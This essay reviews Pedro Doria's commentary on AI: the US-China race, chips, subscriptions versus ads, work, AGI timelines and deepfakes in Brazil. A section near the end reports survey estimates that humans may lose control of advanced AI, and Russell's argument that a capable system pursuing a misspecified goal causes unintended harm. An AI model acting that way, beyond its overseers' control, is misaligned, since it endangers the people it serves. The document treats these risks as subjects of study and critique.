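# Pedro Doria on artificial intelligence, politics and democracy in Brazil

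## Pedro Doria's work and where the commentary on AI appears

Pedro Doria is a Brazilian journalist and author who writes and broadcasts about politics and technology. "I'm both a political and a tech journalist by trade," he told Joseph Lichterman in *Module 4* (2021), an interview for an online journalism course. Doria is a founder of Meio, a digital news outlet that started in 2016 as a morning newsletter and has since added video, podcasts and special reports. He has written about the contest between the United States and China over artificial intelligence, the demands the technology will place on people at work, and when a machine might outdo an ordinary person at most tasks.

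### Newspapers, radio and books

Doria made his career in large newsrooms. According to Brazil Forum's conference panellist biography, *Pedro Doria*, he led newsrooms at O Globo, the Rio de Janeiro daily, and at O Estado de S. Paulo, the São Paulo daily known as Estadão. Editora Record's undated author's note, also titled *Pedro Doria*, adds that in 2012 he headed the O Globo team that won the Esso award, then Brazil's best-known journalism prize, for best contribution to the press. Both biographies mention his time at Stanford University in California. Brazil Forum emphasises the university's location in the heart of Silicon Valley, while Editora Record specifies that he was there on a Knight Fellowship, a programme for working journalists rather than a technical degree.

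Biographies of Doria differ on which newspapers carry his column. Brazil Forum says he writes a weekly column for O Globo and for CBN, a news radio network. Editora Record lists O Globo, Estadão and CBN. DMT Palestras' *Pedro Doria*, a brochure from a speakers' agency, lists O Globo and CBN but not Estadão. The brochure is undated, but it can hardly be older than 2024, because it advertises lectures on the uncertainties of the 2026 presidential election and credits him with more than thirty years of experience and with political analysis going back to 1994.

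That places the column at O Globo in the run-up to the 2026 election. He seems to have written for both O Globo and Estadão for a time, but none of the three descriptions gives the years. The Estadão column had probably ended by the time DMT Palestras wrote its brochure, though the agency might have left Estadão out.

Doria's books are popular history. Brazil Forum singles out *Fascismo à Brasileira* ("Fascism, Brazilian Style"), which covers the rise of the far right under the Brazilian republic and the integralists, a mass movement of the 1930s that took its uniforms and salutes from European fascism. The subtitle ties that history to *bolsonarismo*, the politics around former president Jair Bolsonaro. *Tenentes* ("Lieutenants") tells the story of the army officers' revolts of the 1920s as a thriller. During the revolts, planes and artillery bombarded Brazilian cities and rebels besieged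 a governor in his palace. Two other books, *1565* and *1789*, cover the colonial period.

Doria's history writing is at least a guide to what he is likely to notice about AI. He has written a book on how a far-right movement recruited its members, so he will probably ask how any new medium affects politics. Companies that hire him also seem to want the politics more than the technology. DMT Palestras offers five lectures by him, none of them about AI. They cover the 2026 election and business, the troubles of left and right, polarisation, how to hold a conversation in a divided country, and protectionism and world trade.

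### Meio and Ponto de Partida

Meio sent out its first newsletter in October 2016, on the Monday after the first round of that year's municipal elections. Doria said in the *Module 4* interview that the idea was to give people one thing to read early in the morning to learn what mattered that day. Each edition goes out at 7 a.m. and consists of short news summaries and quotations from other outlets' columnists, with links to the originals. From the beginning, Doria wanted readers to see analysts' views of the news along with the news itself.

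The newsletter has four sections. The first covers politics and economics, mostly national. Another covers how people live, including climate change, cities and changing families, and a third covers culture, including Netflix. The last is about daily life with digital technology, and Doria distinguished it from a gadget page. It covers new Samsung phones and iPhones because Brazilians buy them in large numbers, but changes to WhatsApp and antitrust cases against big technology companies belong there just as much. He holds that an editor's choice of topics must have "a world view behind it", whether the publication is digital or not.

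Advertising pays for the free newsletter, and some readers pay for a version with extra benefits. In April 2021 Doria estimated that it had 115,000 to 120,000 subscribers, of whom 7% or 8% paid, or about 8,000 to 10,000 people. They paid 10 reais a month (about two dollars at the time) or 100 reais a year for a Saturday edition and earlier delivery. The emails are sent one after another, and the last readers could wait until half past eight. Doria thought many subscribers paid simply because they considered journalism worth paying for.

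Many advertisers returned in late 2020, and Meio used the money to hire. A second editor took over most of the daily newsletter, which Doria used to write himself. He kept writing most of the Saturday editions and did more video, which Meio was by then putting on YouTube every day. He was also one of two presenters of a new technology podcast.

*Ponto de Partida* ("Starting Point") is Doria's personal column, a weekly commentary on national politics that Meio publishes on YouTube and as a podcast. It also has a React edition, in which he answers the audience. On 1 May 2026, for example, Doria (2026) spent 37 minutes with Luiza Silvestrini responding to viewers about the Senate's rejection of Jorge Messias, President Lula's nominee for the Supreme Court, and about a demand that liberals like Doria criticise themselves. The title of the episode four days earlier translates as "This Election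 Is Going to Be Hell". AI may well come up in passing, but it is not the show's main subject.

### The July 2024 report

The place to begin with Doria's argued views on AI is *A corrida da inteligência artificial* ("The Artificial Intelligence Race"), a special report that Meio published in July 2024. Doria (2024) wrote two of its essays. The opening essay, which shares the report's title, covers rivalry between countries and between companies, and adapting to work alongside AI. The other, "A IA super-humana" ("Superhuman AI"), discusses when artificial general intelligence will arrive, meaning a system that outperforms an ordinary person at most tasks across varied, economically valuable work.

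In both essays, Doria argues from published figures, much as the newsletter does with the day's news. He did no experiments for them and, as far as the text shows, no interviews. The report lists links to its sources, so a reader can trace most of the numbers. Those in the first essay come from the consultancy McKinsey, MIT, Stanford's annual AI Index and the World Intellectual Property Organization, and those in the second come from a single large survey of AI researchers. The quality of the essays therefore depends a good deal on how well he read those sources.

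The remaining articles are by colleagues, and readers could easily mistake their opinions for Doria's. Nelson Porto, Meio's AI editor, concludes in *A corrida da inteligência artificial* that AI is not properly intelligent and that a language model is unlikely ever to build a working model of the world. Heinar Maracy opens a buyer's guide to AI tools by calling them dumb. Doria's own essay on machine intelligence is much more open to the possibility that machines can be intelligent.

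A few terms recur throughout Doria's commentary on AI. Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request. ChatGPT is built on a large language model, which learns from enormous quantities of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one) and writes by repeating that prediction. Most image generators use diffusion, which starts from visual noise, like television static, and removes it step by step until a picture is left.

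An open model is one that anyone may download and run on their own machines. Doria's example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator that belongs to the British company Stability AI but that people can install on their own servers. A closed model, such as OpenAI's Dall-E, stays on its owner's computers, and others use it through the owner's service. The owner of a closed model can therefore block a request for a fake photograph of a real person, while someone with a private copy of an open model can run it without that filter.

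Even within Meio's report, "open model" has more than one meaning. Thiago Viola of IBM Brazil, whom Guilherme Werneck interviewed for an article on companies, warns against uploading a firm's payment records to an "open model" on the internet. He seems to mean a chatbot open to the public, but most of those, including ChatGPT, run on closed models in Doria's sense.

### Who reads Meio

For the same report, Meio surveyed its readers in early July 2024, and 544 of them answered. Of these, 61% had a postgraduate qualification and another 30% had finished university. 36% were already paying for an AI service.

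Of the respondents, 64% said they used AI for research, 53% for writing text, 48% for summaries, 42% for translation, 17% for programming and 2% for emotional support, while 11% did not use it at all. Among respondents at private companies, 77% said their employer allowed AI without coordinating its use, and 3% said their employer banned it. More than half of the respondents said they already saw financial returns and efficiency gains from AI at work, though this is their impression rather than a measurement.

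The respondents do not represent Brazil, where most adults have no university degree, since about nine in ten of them had one. They may not represent Meio's readership either, because they chose to answer, and people who already use AI have more reason to fill in a questionnaire about it. The margin of error for a random sample of 544, about four percentage points, means little here because it doesn't account for who chose to answer. Still, the survey gives a fair idea of the public Doria had in mind. When he tells readers in the first essay that they will have to learn to question a machine well, he is addressing graduates, many of whom already used chatbots.

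### The statements on AI, by date

Doria talks about AI more often than he writes about it in places open to everyone. O Globo has a paywall, so the newspaper column is mainly for subscribers, and Meio reserves its Saturday edition for readers who pay. *Ponto de Partida* is video and audio. The radio column and the technology podcast are audio. The dated items that deal directly with AI are these:

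- **July 2024, text.** The two signed essays in Meio's report.
- **6 April 2026, radio.** Doria (2026), in *IA tem emoções?* ("Does AI Have Emotions?"), discussed a study by the AI company Anthropic that maps emotions in AI models. This was an episode of *Vida Digital* ("Digital Life"), his column on CBN, and ran for a little over six minutes.
- **7 July 2026, podcast.** Meio's *Pedro + Cora* (2026) is a technology show that Doria presents on Tuesdays and Thursdays with Cora Rónai, another veteran of the field. In this episode they took up the optimistic case for AI made by the Canadian investor Chamath Palihapitiya, and what the technology does to markets, productivity and society.
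- **9 July 2026, podcast.** The same pair debated whether AI tools are replacing Google as the way people search, and how the answers differ.
- **14 July 2026, podcast.** They talked about synthetic voices that now have human pauses and accents, about what AI reveals of Brazil's regional accents, and about audiobooks and translation.

The essays are much better evidence of Doria's views than the published descriptions of his broadcasts. The essays contain premises and conclusions that readers can check, while the descriptions establish that he discussed a subject on a given day but very little about what he thinks of it. CBN's summary of the April episode, for instance, includes no verdict on whether AI models feel anything. Meio promotes the Palihapitiya episode as a confrontation between the pessimistic view and "real data" on innovation. That leans towards the optimists, but it is promotional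 copy and the wording may not be Doria's.

Nothing on the list is from 2025, but Doria may still have commented on AI that year, since he works for many outlets and much of his output is spoken or behind a paywall.

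## Countries, companies and workers in the AI race

In the opening essay of the July 2024 report, written in what he called year two of the AI race, Doria uses the word "race" literally. The internet took about twenty years to reach almost everyone, and he reports that most analysts expected AI to take half as long. By his figures, the world's total computing power doubles every two years, while the part used to train AI models grows tenfold every year. He sees several contests going on at once: the United States against China, chip makers against one another, rival ways of charging for AI, and a race to adapt to working alongside AI, which many of the people who should be taking part have not noticed.

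### Why a democracy should win

Doria starts with patent counts, in which China leads. It holds 61% of all AI patents up to 2023, while the United States holds 21%. Of the twenty organisations with the most AI patents, thirteen are Chinese, four American, two Japanese and one South Korean. Tencent is first, ahead of the insurer Ping An, the search company Baidu and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. IBM, the highest-ranked American company, is fifth.

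He then argues that patents are misleading, because an idea in technology has value only once it becomes a product. In 2023 the United States developed 61 AI models, the European Union 21 and China 15. He writes that the Chinese have great difficulty putting their ideas into practice. He blames the way the country is run, and supports this by discussing computing power, money and data, which anyone building a model needs in large amounts.

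Doria thinks China's best chance is in computing power. American export limits make it hard for Chinese companies to get suitable chips and build large training centres, but he expects China's "formidable" industry to solve that within a few years.

Doria cites US$47 billion of American investment in 2022 against US$13 billion of Chinese. He thinks China has enough money but has trouble finding places to invest it. Much of the American money is private and goes to competing private companies, led by scientists in their thirties who want to change the world and become famous and very rich. This produces many original start-ups with products already on sale, and many investors share the risk. The Chinese government had spent five years reining in the country's technology leaders. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba and once a regular at international conferences, went silent. Other founders understood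 that they could get rich but should not stand out or have ideas of their own, so investors had less to choose from.

Doria considers data one of the hardest resources to find, because it has to be plentiful, varied, good and well organised. A government that restricts the open internet makes developers apply for permission to use information. The paperwork slows them down, and the controls on access reduce the number of companies that could build anything.

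Doria concludes that the American way of developing technology has a clear advantage "at least at the start", and would have it even without the chip restrictions.

His numbers support this less firmly than he suggests. The model counts match those in Stanford's AI Index, which includes only models that its compilers judge notable, but he doesn't mention that restriction. The same count puts the European Union ahead of China, and few people would have ranked the two industries that way even in 2024. The investment figures have a worse problem. They match the AI Index's totals for private investment, so they leave out whatever the Chinese state spent, a serious omission in a comparison between private capital and a one-party state.

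### DeepSeek and the standing of Chinese models

The essay's argument faced its first serious test six months later, when the Chinese start-up DeepSeek launched its chatbot on 20 January 2025. Within a week it had overtaken ChatGPT in American downloads, according to Congresso em Foco, a Brazilian political news site, which also reported that the big technology companies lost US$1 trillion in market value in New York. The site contrasted DeepSeek's training cost of US$6 million with the billions that American companies had invested. The two figures aren't comparable, because the US$6 million covers only the final training run of one model and excludes research, staff and the purchase of machines. Even so, a Chinese company with restricted access to chips had made a competitive product, the step Doria said the Chinese found so difficult.

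DeepSeek is a private start-up with a technically minded founder, much like the American ones in the essay. It comes from Hangzhou, where Jack Ma founded Alibaba. Its success therefore fits Doria's idea of what sort of company innovates but counts against his idea of where such companies can grow.

Doria's claim that censorship deprives a model of training material has slightly better support, though less than it might seem. When Correio Braziliense (2025), the daily newspaper of Brazil's capital, tried the chatbot that January, it apologised and avoided a question about the Tiananmen Square massacre. Its answers also named Joe Biden as the current president, nine days after Donald Trump's inauguration. The Biden mistake has nothing to do with censorship, because any model without access to current news will make mistakes of that kind. The Tiananmen answer does reflect political control over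 what a chatbot may tell its users, but it does not show that the model lacked training material, since a very capable model can still refuse to discuss 1989.

Doria claimed only that the United States had an advantage at the start of the race, but he attributed it to the way China is run. An obstacle that serious should have kept China from releasing a competitive product within six months of the essay, though one strong launch does not put China level with the United States. If export limits explain much of the American lead, the political system explains less of it.

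### Nvidia as the bottleneck

In Doria's account, the chip race began with video games. Three engineers founded Nvidia in Silicon Valley in 1993, when computers were moving from black screens of text to colour displays with folders and a mouse pointer. Games needed pictures faster than an ordinary processor could draw them, so the founders designed a second chip just for drawing. From 2012 the chief executive, Jensen Huang, concentrated on chips for AI. Graphics chips suited this work because drawing a picture and training a neural network both require enormous numbers of simple calculations that a chip can do at the same time.

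In June 2024 Nvidia briefly became the world's most valuable company, at US$3.34 trillion. Doria cites an estimate by Mizuho Securities that Nvidia made between 70% and 95% of the chips that do most of the computing in AI training centres. He infers that Nvidia is the largest bottleneck in AI, because developers would train more models, and faster, if the company could produce more chips. AMD, Intel and others were working on alternatives, so he expected that Nvidia would "inevitably" lose its near-monopoly and that AI would then advance faster.

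This argument leaves out manufacturing. Nvidia designs its chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced ones, as it does for AMD. If the shortage is in TSMC's manufacturing capacity, a successful rival to Nvidia will compete for the same production lines. Buyers may pay less, but they won't necessarily get many more chips.

The forecast is also hard to check because Doria gives no date and the Mizuho range is so wide. Nvidia's share could fall from 90% to 72%, a severe loss, and still be within that range.

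DeepSeek pointed to another way out of the bottleneck, which the essay does not discuss. In *What is DeepSeek and what does it mean for US equity markets?*, Patel explained to clients of the Brazilian bank Itaú that Nvidia had lost about US$593 billion in market value, the largest one-day fall on record. Although no rival chip had appeared, investors had seen a good model that seemed cheap to train and worried that developers would need fewer chips. The opposite may be true, since cheaper training also lets more companies train models, which can raise total demand for chips.

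### Subscriptions or advertising

Doria also asks who will pay for AI, and he treats the dispute between open and closed models as part of the same question. Search engines, social networks and YouTube chose to be free and fund themselves through advertising, turning their users' personal data into income. In 2024, AI companies seemed to prefer subscriptions, as makers of professional software do.

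He thinks they had good reason. An AI system can draw conclusions about a person's finances, health, sexuality and relationships, and will get better at it. People increasingly understand how much privacy they lose to digital advertising, and a subscription, he writes, guarantees that private matters will stay private. He therefore found it reasonable to expect subscriptions to prevail. But he objects that they will make life easier only for those who can pay, and so increase inequality.

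The guarantee is weaker than he suggests. A subscription removes one motive for exploiting personal data, but the company can still store conversations, train on them or have them stolen. Subscribers depend on the contract and the law for protection.

The choice was also never so stark. ChatGPT already had free and paid versions when the essay came out, and Meio itself is funded by both advertising and subscriptions. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *We need to talk about the gigantism of artificial intelligence* cites an OpenAI study that ranks Brazil third in the world for ChatGPT users, with more than 50 million a month. Probably only a small share of them pay. The inequality Doria feared has thus taken a milder form, in which most people can use a chatbot and paying customers get a better one.

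By March 2026 ChatGPT also carried ads, and The Information, an American technology news site, reported that OpenAI's first advertisers could not prove that the ads worked. Advertisers who can't measure results tend to leave, which would make subscriptions matter more. To keep advertisers, OpenAI would have to show what people did after seeing an ad, which usually means tracking users more closely. Doria was too confident that subscriptions would win, but his reason for preferring them has become stronger now that ads appear next to conversations about debts and illnesses.

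### What is left for people to do

Among the contests in the essay, Doria addresses his readers most directly about adapting to AI at work. He starts with Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI and sold all its AI products under the name Copilot. In his view, the name is meant to reassure people that AI will help them and not take their jobs. He notes that executives across the industry repeat this message in interviews. He also cites a report by the consultancy McKinsey that reaches the same conclusion. It says AI can automate some tasks but has greater potential to extend what people can do, by taking over tedious work and leaving more time for creative and strategic work.

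Doria argues that people do much of their mental work almost automatically, and that algorithms will be able to do that part. Workers will be left with what AI cannot solve, which is checking, reflecting and drawing connections. He considers this the hardest and most enjoyable part of a job. Their days will therefore be more demanding, even if AI makes the country richer and causes no wave of unemployment. Anyone without the habit of thinking critically will have to acquire it through practice, and asking a machine a precise question will become a sophisticated skill. He expects this change at every level, from cashier to chief executive.

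The weak point in Doria's argument is the evidence that AI helps workers more than it replaces them. He defends the McKinsey report as more than a guess because its researchers interviewed AI developers and people in many industries who already used AI. But people who use AI at work still have jobs, so those interviews would leave out a translator whose client switched to a chatbot. The developers belong to the industry whose reassurances Doria has just identified as marketing, so their agreement with McKinsey adds little. McKinsey also earns fees by advising companies on new technology.

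Even if McKinsey is right about tasks, the conclusion about jobs doesn't follow. Suppose ten analysts spend 60% of their time on routine work and an AI system takes over all of it. There would be enough work left for four people. Whether the other six keep their jobs depends on whether the firm finds more analysis worth doing, which can't be determined from a list of human skills.

Doria's distinction between routine work and judgement also reflects what AI tools could do in 2024. Developers have since built systems that do a good deal of checking and problem-solving themselves. His advice to practise thinking still makes sense, but following it no longer keeps a worker's job safe.

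No statement by Doria on how ChatGPT affects journalism has been found. The nearest thing is the *Pedro + Cora* episode of 9 July 2026 on AI and Google, which Meio advertised with the claim that AI tools are "swallowing" the search engine. The episode also covered how publishers and others try to get into the results, which matters to news sites because they depend on search for readers. Journalism would also be a good test of the essay, because summarising other outlets' news every morning is the sort of work he expects machines to absorb, while choosing what to include is the sort he expects people to keep.

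### Silicon Valley and the Trump government

Doria ends his discussion of business models by arguing that the companies developing the technology should not make decisions of this kind alone. Legislators and, above all, the public have to take part. He also suspects that the companies lobby for regulation partly to keep free competitors out. He wrote this before Trump returned to office, and no dated comment by him on Silicon Valley's closeness to the new government has been found. That closeness still matters to his argument, because he contrasts American founders, who answer to investors and rivals, with Chinese founders, who have to consider how Beijing will react.

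On the day DeepSeek launched its chatbot, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Elon Musk sat in front of the incoming cabinet at Trump's inauguration. The Intercept (2025) also listed Tim Cook of Apple and Sam Altman of OpenAI among the guests, and linked the industry's change of allegiance to looser hate speech rules at Meta and public money for data centres. Lee (2026) recalled in *The ‘Tech Left’ Stirs, But It’s Different This Time* that the executives had helped to pay for the ceremony. Eight years earlier, Google co-founder Sergey Brin had joined a protest against Trump's travel ban. OSW, a Warsaw research centre, adds that the companies' influence goes beyond campaign donations because they control products and platforms that voters use.

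If founders court a president because he can hurt or enrich them, America's system looks somewhat more like the system Doria attributes to China. It is also harder to assume that the firms will keep competing freely, because government favours can decide who wins.

However, the alliance between technology leaders and Trump may be one of convenience that either side can leave. UnHerd, a British opinion site, described technology leaders moving back towards the political centre in early 2026. Tariffs disrupt their production abroad, and limits on H-1B visas cut off the skilled foreigners they hire. After immigration agents shot two people in Minneapolis, Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke of "the horror we are seeing in Minnesota", and Altman told his staff that the immigration agency was "going too far". Part of Trump's movement also distrusts the companies and, according to OSW, fears that a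 technology oligarchy will dominate American politics. Doria's contrast partly holds, because a Chinese founder who wanted to talk about his government as Amodei did would have to consider Jack Ma's example. But Altman was speaking only to employees, and even UnHerd acknowledges that the billionaires still placate Trump in public.

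## When machines might surpass people, and with what risk

In "A IA super-humana", the other essay he wrote for the July 2024 report, Doria asks when an artificial intelligence will surpass "our best brains". He answers mostly with dates forecast by companies and researchers, which are difficult to compare because the forecasts are not all about the same thing.

### The Turing test

The essay begins with the test of machine intelligence that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In Doria's version, a person holds a conversation with a computer in another room. If the person can't tell after a series of questions and answers whether a human or a machine is replying, the machine is intelligent. Doria writes that computers have passed this test many times over ten years and now pass it every day, yet people still don't consider them intelligent. He argues that people become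 stricter about what would count as real artificial intelligence as it gets closer.

Turing's own version was harder because the machine competes with a real person. A judge exchanges typed messages with both and has to work out which is which. Everyday use of a chatbot is not a test in either version, since the user usually knows what is replying. "Every day" is therefore too strong, although by 2024 chatbots wrote well enough to pass for people in many short exchanges.

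Doria says that people "improve" the criterion when they raise it after a machine meets it. Some people see this as unfair to machines, which can never meet a standard that rises whenever they reach it. Doria is probably right. Chatbots turned out to converse fluently while failing at simple problems, which suggests that conversation was a poor measure all along. But someone still has to say in advance what a good measure would be.

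### A definition based on work

Doria judges whether machines surpass people by the work they can do. He says experts have in mind a system that can read a large company's documents, check the figures and close the accounts, or keep the diaries of many executives at once, or diagnose difficult diseases. They do not expect it to write poetry with the grace of Manuel Bandeira, the Brazilian modernist, or to draw like Picasso. He therefore adopts a definition of AGI that he says is gaining acceptance, under which a system must do varied work of real economic value and perform better than a normal person at most tasks.

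This definition is much easier to check than "intelligence", but the examples set a higher standard than the definition does. A normal person cannot close a large company's accounts or diagnose a rare disease. A machine could beat normal people at most tasks and still be worse than an accountant at accounting. Both standards are far below "our best brains".

Doria also leaves unclear whether physical work counts. He mentions Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's joke that he would accept a machine as AGI if it could walk into a house, find the kitchen and make coffee. Doria adds that this is harder than it sounds, but all his own examples are desk work or close to it.

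### The companies' dates

According to Doria, OpenAI aimed to reach AGI by 2027, then three years away. Jensen Huang of Nvidia spoke of a five-year window, which would end in 2029. Meio's list of links has no source for either date.

Doria explains why people in the industry expected AGI so soon. The more data and computing power a company uses to train a model, the more capable the model becomes. That had been true so far, with each generation noticeably better than the last. Companies were adding more data and computing power, so if they carried on, AGI would arrive at some point.

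The last step of this argument is weak. Steady improvement shows the direction of progress but not how much data or computing power AGI needs, so it can't be used to predict a date. Doria's colleague Nelson Porto also warned in the same Meio report that developers would use up most of the text, sound and images available for training within two or three years. Doria doesn't address this objection, but models have kept improving quickly through 2026, so any data shortage has not stopped them.

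Doria doubted the dates, writing that the industry's timetable contained a dose of propaganda, of "selling dreams". His suspicion is reasonable, since OpenAI needs investors and Huang sells the chips that everyone would have to buy. But a motive to exaggerate doesn't show how accurate the dates are, and as of December 2026 neither deadline has passed.

### What the researchers were asked

Doria turns to a survey for a less self-interested opinion. He writes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked 2,788 researchers with peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals when AGI might arrive, and calculated a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

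Both percentages are correct, but parts of the survey's description are wrong. The essay links to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Most of the team belonged to AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, and others came from the universities of Bonn and Oxford. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also in Berkeley, is best known for warning that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, so crediting it with the survey could make a reader suspect an agenda behind the survey. The survey had 2,778 respondents, not 2,788, and five of the six venues where they had published were conferences.

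Those slips are minor. A bigger limitation is that the 2047 estimate uses answers from only 1,714 people, because the team gave each respondent only some of the questions. The team had written to everyone they could find who published at the six venues in 2022, and 15% replied. They checked whether the people who replied had unusual opinions and found no differences large enough to change the results much.

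The biggest problem is that Grace and colleagues asked about "high-level machine intelligence", not AGI as Doria defines it. High-level machine intelligence is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and to say when such machines would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts them.

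| | Doria's AGI | High-level machine intelligence in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks | Most | Every task, except where being human is itself an advantage |
| Compared with | A normal person | Human workers |
| Cost | Not part of the definition | Cheaper than human workers |

The survey's milestone is much harder to reach than AGI as Doria defines it. If the researchers were right about 2047, AGI in his sense should come earlier, perhaps much earlier. Part of the gap between 2027 and 2047 may therefore come from the difference in definitions, though Doria presents the survey as a sober check on the industry's dates.

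The 2047 date also depends on how the team asked the question. They gave half the respondents fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take to reach each. They gave the other half fixed periods and asked for the probability. They then fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The fixed probabilities produced an even chance after 17 years, or about 2040, and the fixed periods produced one after 34 years, or about 2057.

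A third wording changed the answer far more. When the team asked 774 respondents when machines could take over every *occupation*, rather than every task, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they were nearly seventy years apart and the team could not explain why.

Doria tells his readers that the answers varied widely. He could have added that the 50% date had moved thirteen years closer since the previous survey in 2022, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. For a reader in 2024, that shift was probably more informative than the date itself, because it showed how quickly researchers were changing their minds.

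### Six levels

Doria's last tool is a scale that the AI laboratory Google DeepMind presented in 2023. It has six levels: No AI, Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces part of the scale. A Competent system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system reaches the 90th percentile, a Virtuoso system reaches the 99th, and a Superhuman system outperforms everyone.

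Doria gives the same percentages, but he describes Competent as matching half of adults and leaves out "skilled", which makes the level much easier to reach. Most adults cannot program, so a machine that writes a few lines of working code already beats half of them. It would have to write better code to beat half of all programmers.

He also leaves out DeepMind's separate ratings for narrow and general ability. In 2024 a language model could be Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging as a general system. Doria puts that year's AI on the second level, Emerging, which matches the 2024 table, where Competent AGI is listed as "not yet achieved".

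The dates in Doria's essay refer to different levels on this scale. AGI in his sense is roughly the Competent level, one step above where he placed the technology in 2024. The survey's milestone and the "best brains" of his opening question are both near the top. Getting from the lower level to the higher could take a long time or very little. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within a given time after high-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 10% for two years and 60% for thirty.

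Placing a system on the scale is difficult, even though the scale uses percentages. The 2024 table rates AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as a Virtuoso, while *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes the same program as superhuman. People will also disagree about how to rate systems in most of the economy, where success is less clear than in a board game.

### Late 2026

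The survey's forecasts for mathematics were too slow. In 2023 the researchers thought it would take 22 years for AI to have an even chance of proving theorems fit for the top journals, and 27 years for it to solve long-standing open problems, but AI had done both by late 2026. IHU Unisinos, an institute at a Jesuit university in southern Brazil, describes two cases from that year. In one, Anthropic's model Claude found a construction that the computer scientist Donald Knuth then proved correct. Knuth said he might have to revise his opinions about generative AI. The other case concerns a conjecture in number theory that Paul Erdős and two colleagues posed in 1966.

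The researchers also got the order wrong. They expected a machine to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, before it could do publishable mathematics, but the mathematics came first. This is a reason to distrust 2047 as a date for intellectual work. However, the survey's definition covers every task, so a machine that can't wire a house doesn't meet it.

The best systems of late 2026 have a good claim to exceed a normal person at most tasks done at a computer. Doria's placing of AI on the second level was fair in July 2024 but is now out of date. Whether AGI has arrived by his definition depends largely on how much physical work one includes, which he leaves open.

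There is still no agreed way to tell when machines have surpassed people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on DeepMind's levels, cites a lack of empirical grounding and proposes comparing machines with people across the main abilities that make up human cognition. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues against using AGI as a benchmark, because abilities arrive unevenly and no clear point marks its arrival. An AI system could threaten national security while being unable to fold clothes. The paper argues that governments should instead watch for a few dangerous abilities, namely sophisticated cyberattacks, expert virology, and AI research without human help. The same objection applies to Doria's essay, since a reader who waits for machines to beat ordinary people at most tasks may miss a dangerous ability that arrives earlier.

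### Catastrophic risk

Doria discusses how to define superhuman AI and when it might arrive, but not whether people could control it. His definition makes that question easy to miss because it describes how well a system works and leaves out its goals and whether anyone can stop it.

In the survey Doria used, Grace and colleagues summarised an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced system will do exactly what it is asked, even when the people asking meant something else. A machine given a badly chosen goal may pursue it very capably, with results nobody intended. Of those who answered, 41% called this a very important problem and another 13% put it among the most important in the field.

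The team also asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. They put the question in three ways, to different groups:

| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

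These numbers need as much caution as the dates. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall, the subject of the first question. Yet its median estimate was twice as high, so the respondents were not making precise calculations. While 68.3% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. A reader who learns from Doria that these researchers expect superhuman machines by about 2047 would surely also want to know how much risk they see.

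The same researchers were divided about a slowdown. When asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower one, 38% a faster one and 27% the current one. But 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

In the report's opening essay, Doria worries about AI tools without filters in a society that already has growing discrimination, disinformation and political instability. These are harms that people do to one another with AI. His suspicion about the companies' motives for lobbying may be justified, but it doesn't show that their safety warnings are wrong, and the survey found the same concerns among researchers well beyond a few large companies.

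No later statement by Doria has been found on catastrophic risk, calls for a pause or slowdown, or international AI safety talks, so any change in his views cannot be dated.

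## Deepfakes, elections, platforms and AI regulation in Brazil

In the July 2024 race essay, the business question of whether AI models should be open or closed leads Doria to his concern about what AI could do to Brazilian politics. He sees advantages in open models but thinks they could make an unstable political climate worse.

### Open models and the lobby for regulation

Doria's example is Stable Diffusion, which he says people may use freely if they share any changes they make. He argues that a large community should then form around the model and make it better than its competitors, though he adds that the industry was still debating how to make money this way. The original Stable Diffusion licence, however, lets people keep their changes private, but anyone who passes the model on must also pass on its list of forbidden uses.

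Doria thinks AI markets risk becoming very concentrated, and that open models limit the damage because customers always have a free alternative. Open models also let more people examine how the technology works, and they widen access, since people can make whatever pictures they like, cheaply and without limits.

The absence of limits is also his main objection. Closed rivals such as Dall-E and Midjourney filter out pornography, extreme violence and fake photographs of real people. He calls the risk of opening up unfiltered tools "not trivial" when politics is already unstable.

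Meanwhile, the large technology companies were lobbying for AI regulation and warning about safety. Doria thinks they were partly asking for a protected market, with rules so strict that open models could not exist. He doesn't conclude that the danger is invented. He complains that nobody had ever debated free access to AI tools in depth or in public, and he wants legislators, and above all society, to have that debate.

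These concerns are hard to address together. Because users can strip the filter from an open model, a law requiring effective filters on every image generator would come close to banning open models, which Doria suspects is what the big companies want. Protecting open models would mean that some people will run them unfiltered. Doria describes both dangers but doesn't say which he would rather accept.

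His point about scrutiny is also weaker than it looks. A downloaded image model consists largely of numbers that no one can read like program code. Researchers can test it more freely than a closed model, but they can't tell from the numbers alone which pictures the company trained it on.

According to Doria, Stanford's AI Index found that closed tools performed 24.2% better than open ones. If so, open models were not yet much of a threat to the big companies, though the companies may have been thinking ahead. The gap does little to reduce the risk of deepfakes, since a weaker model may still produce a fake photograph good enough to fool someone scrolling on a phone.

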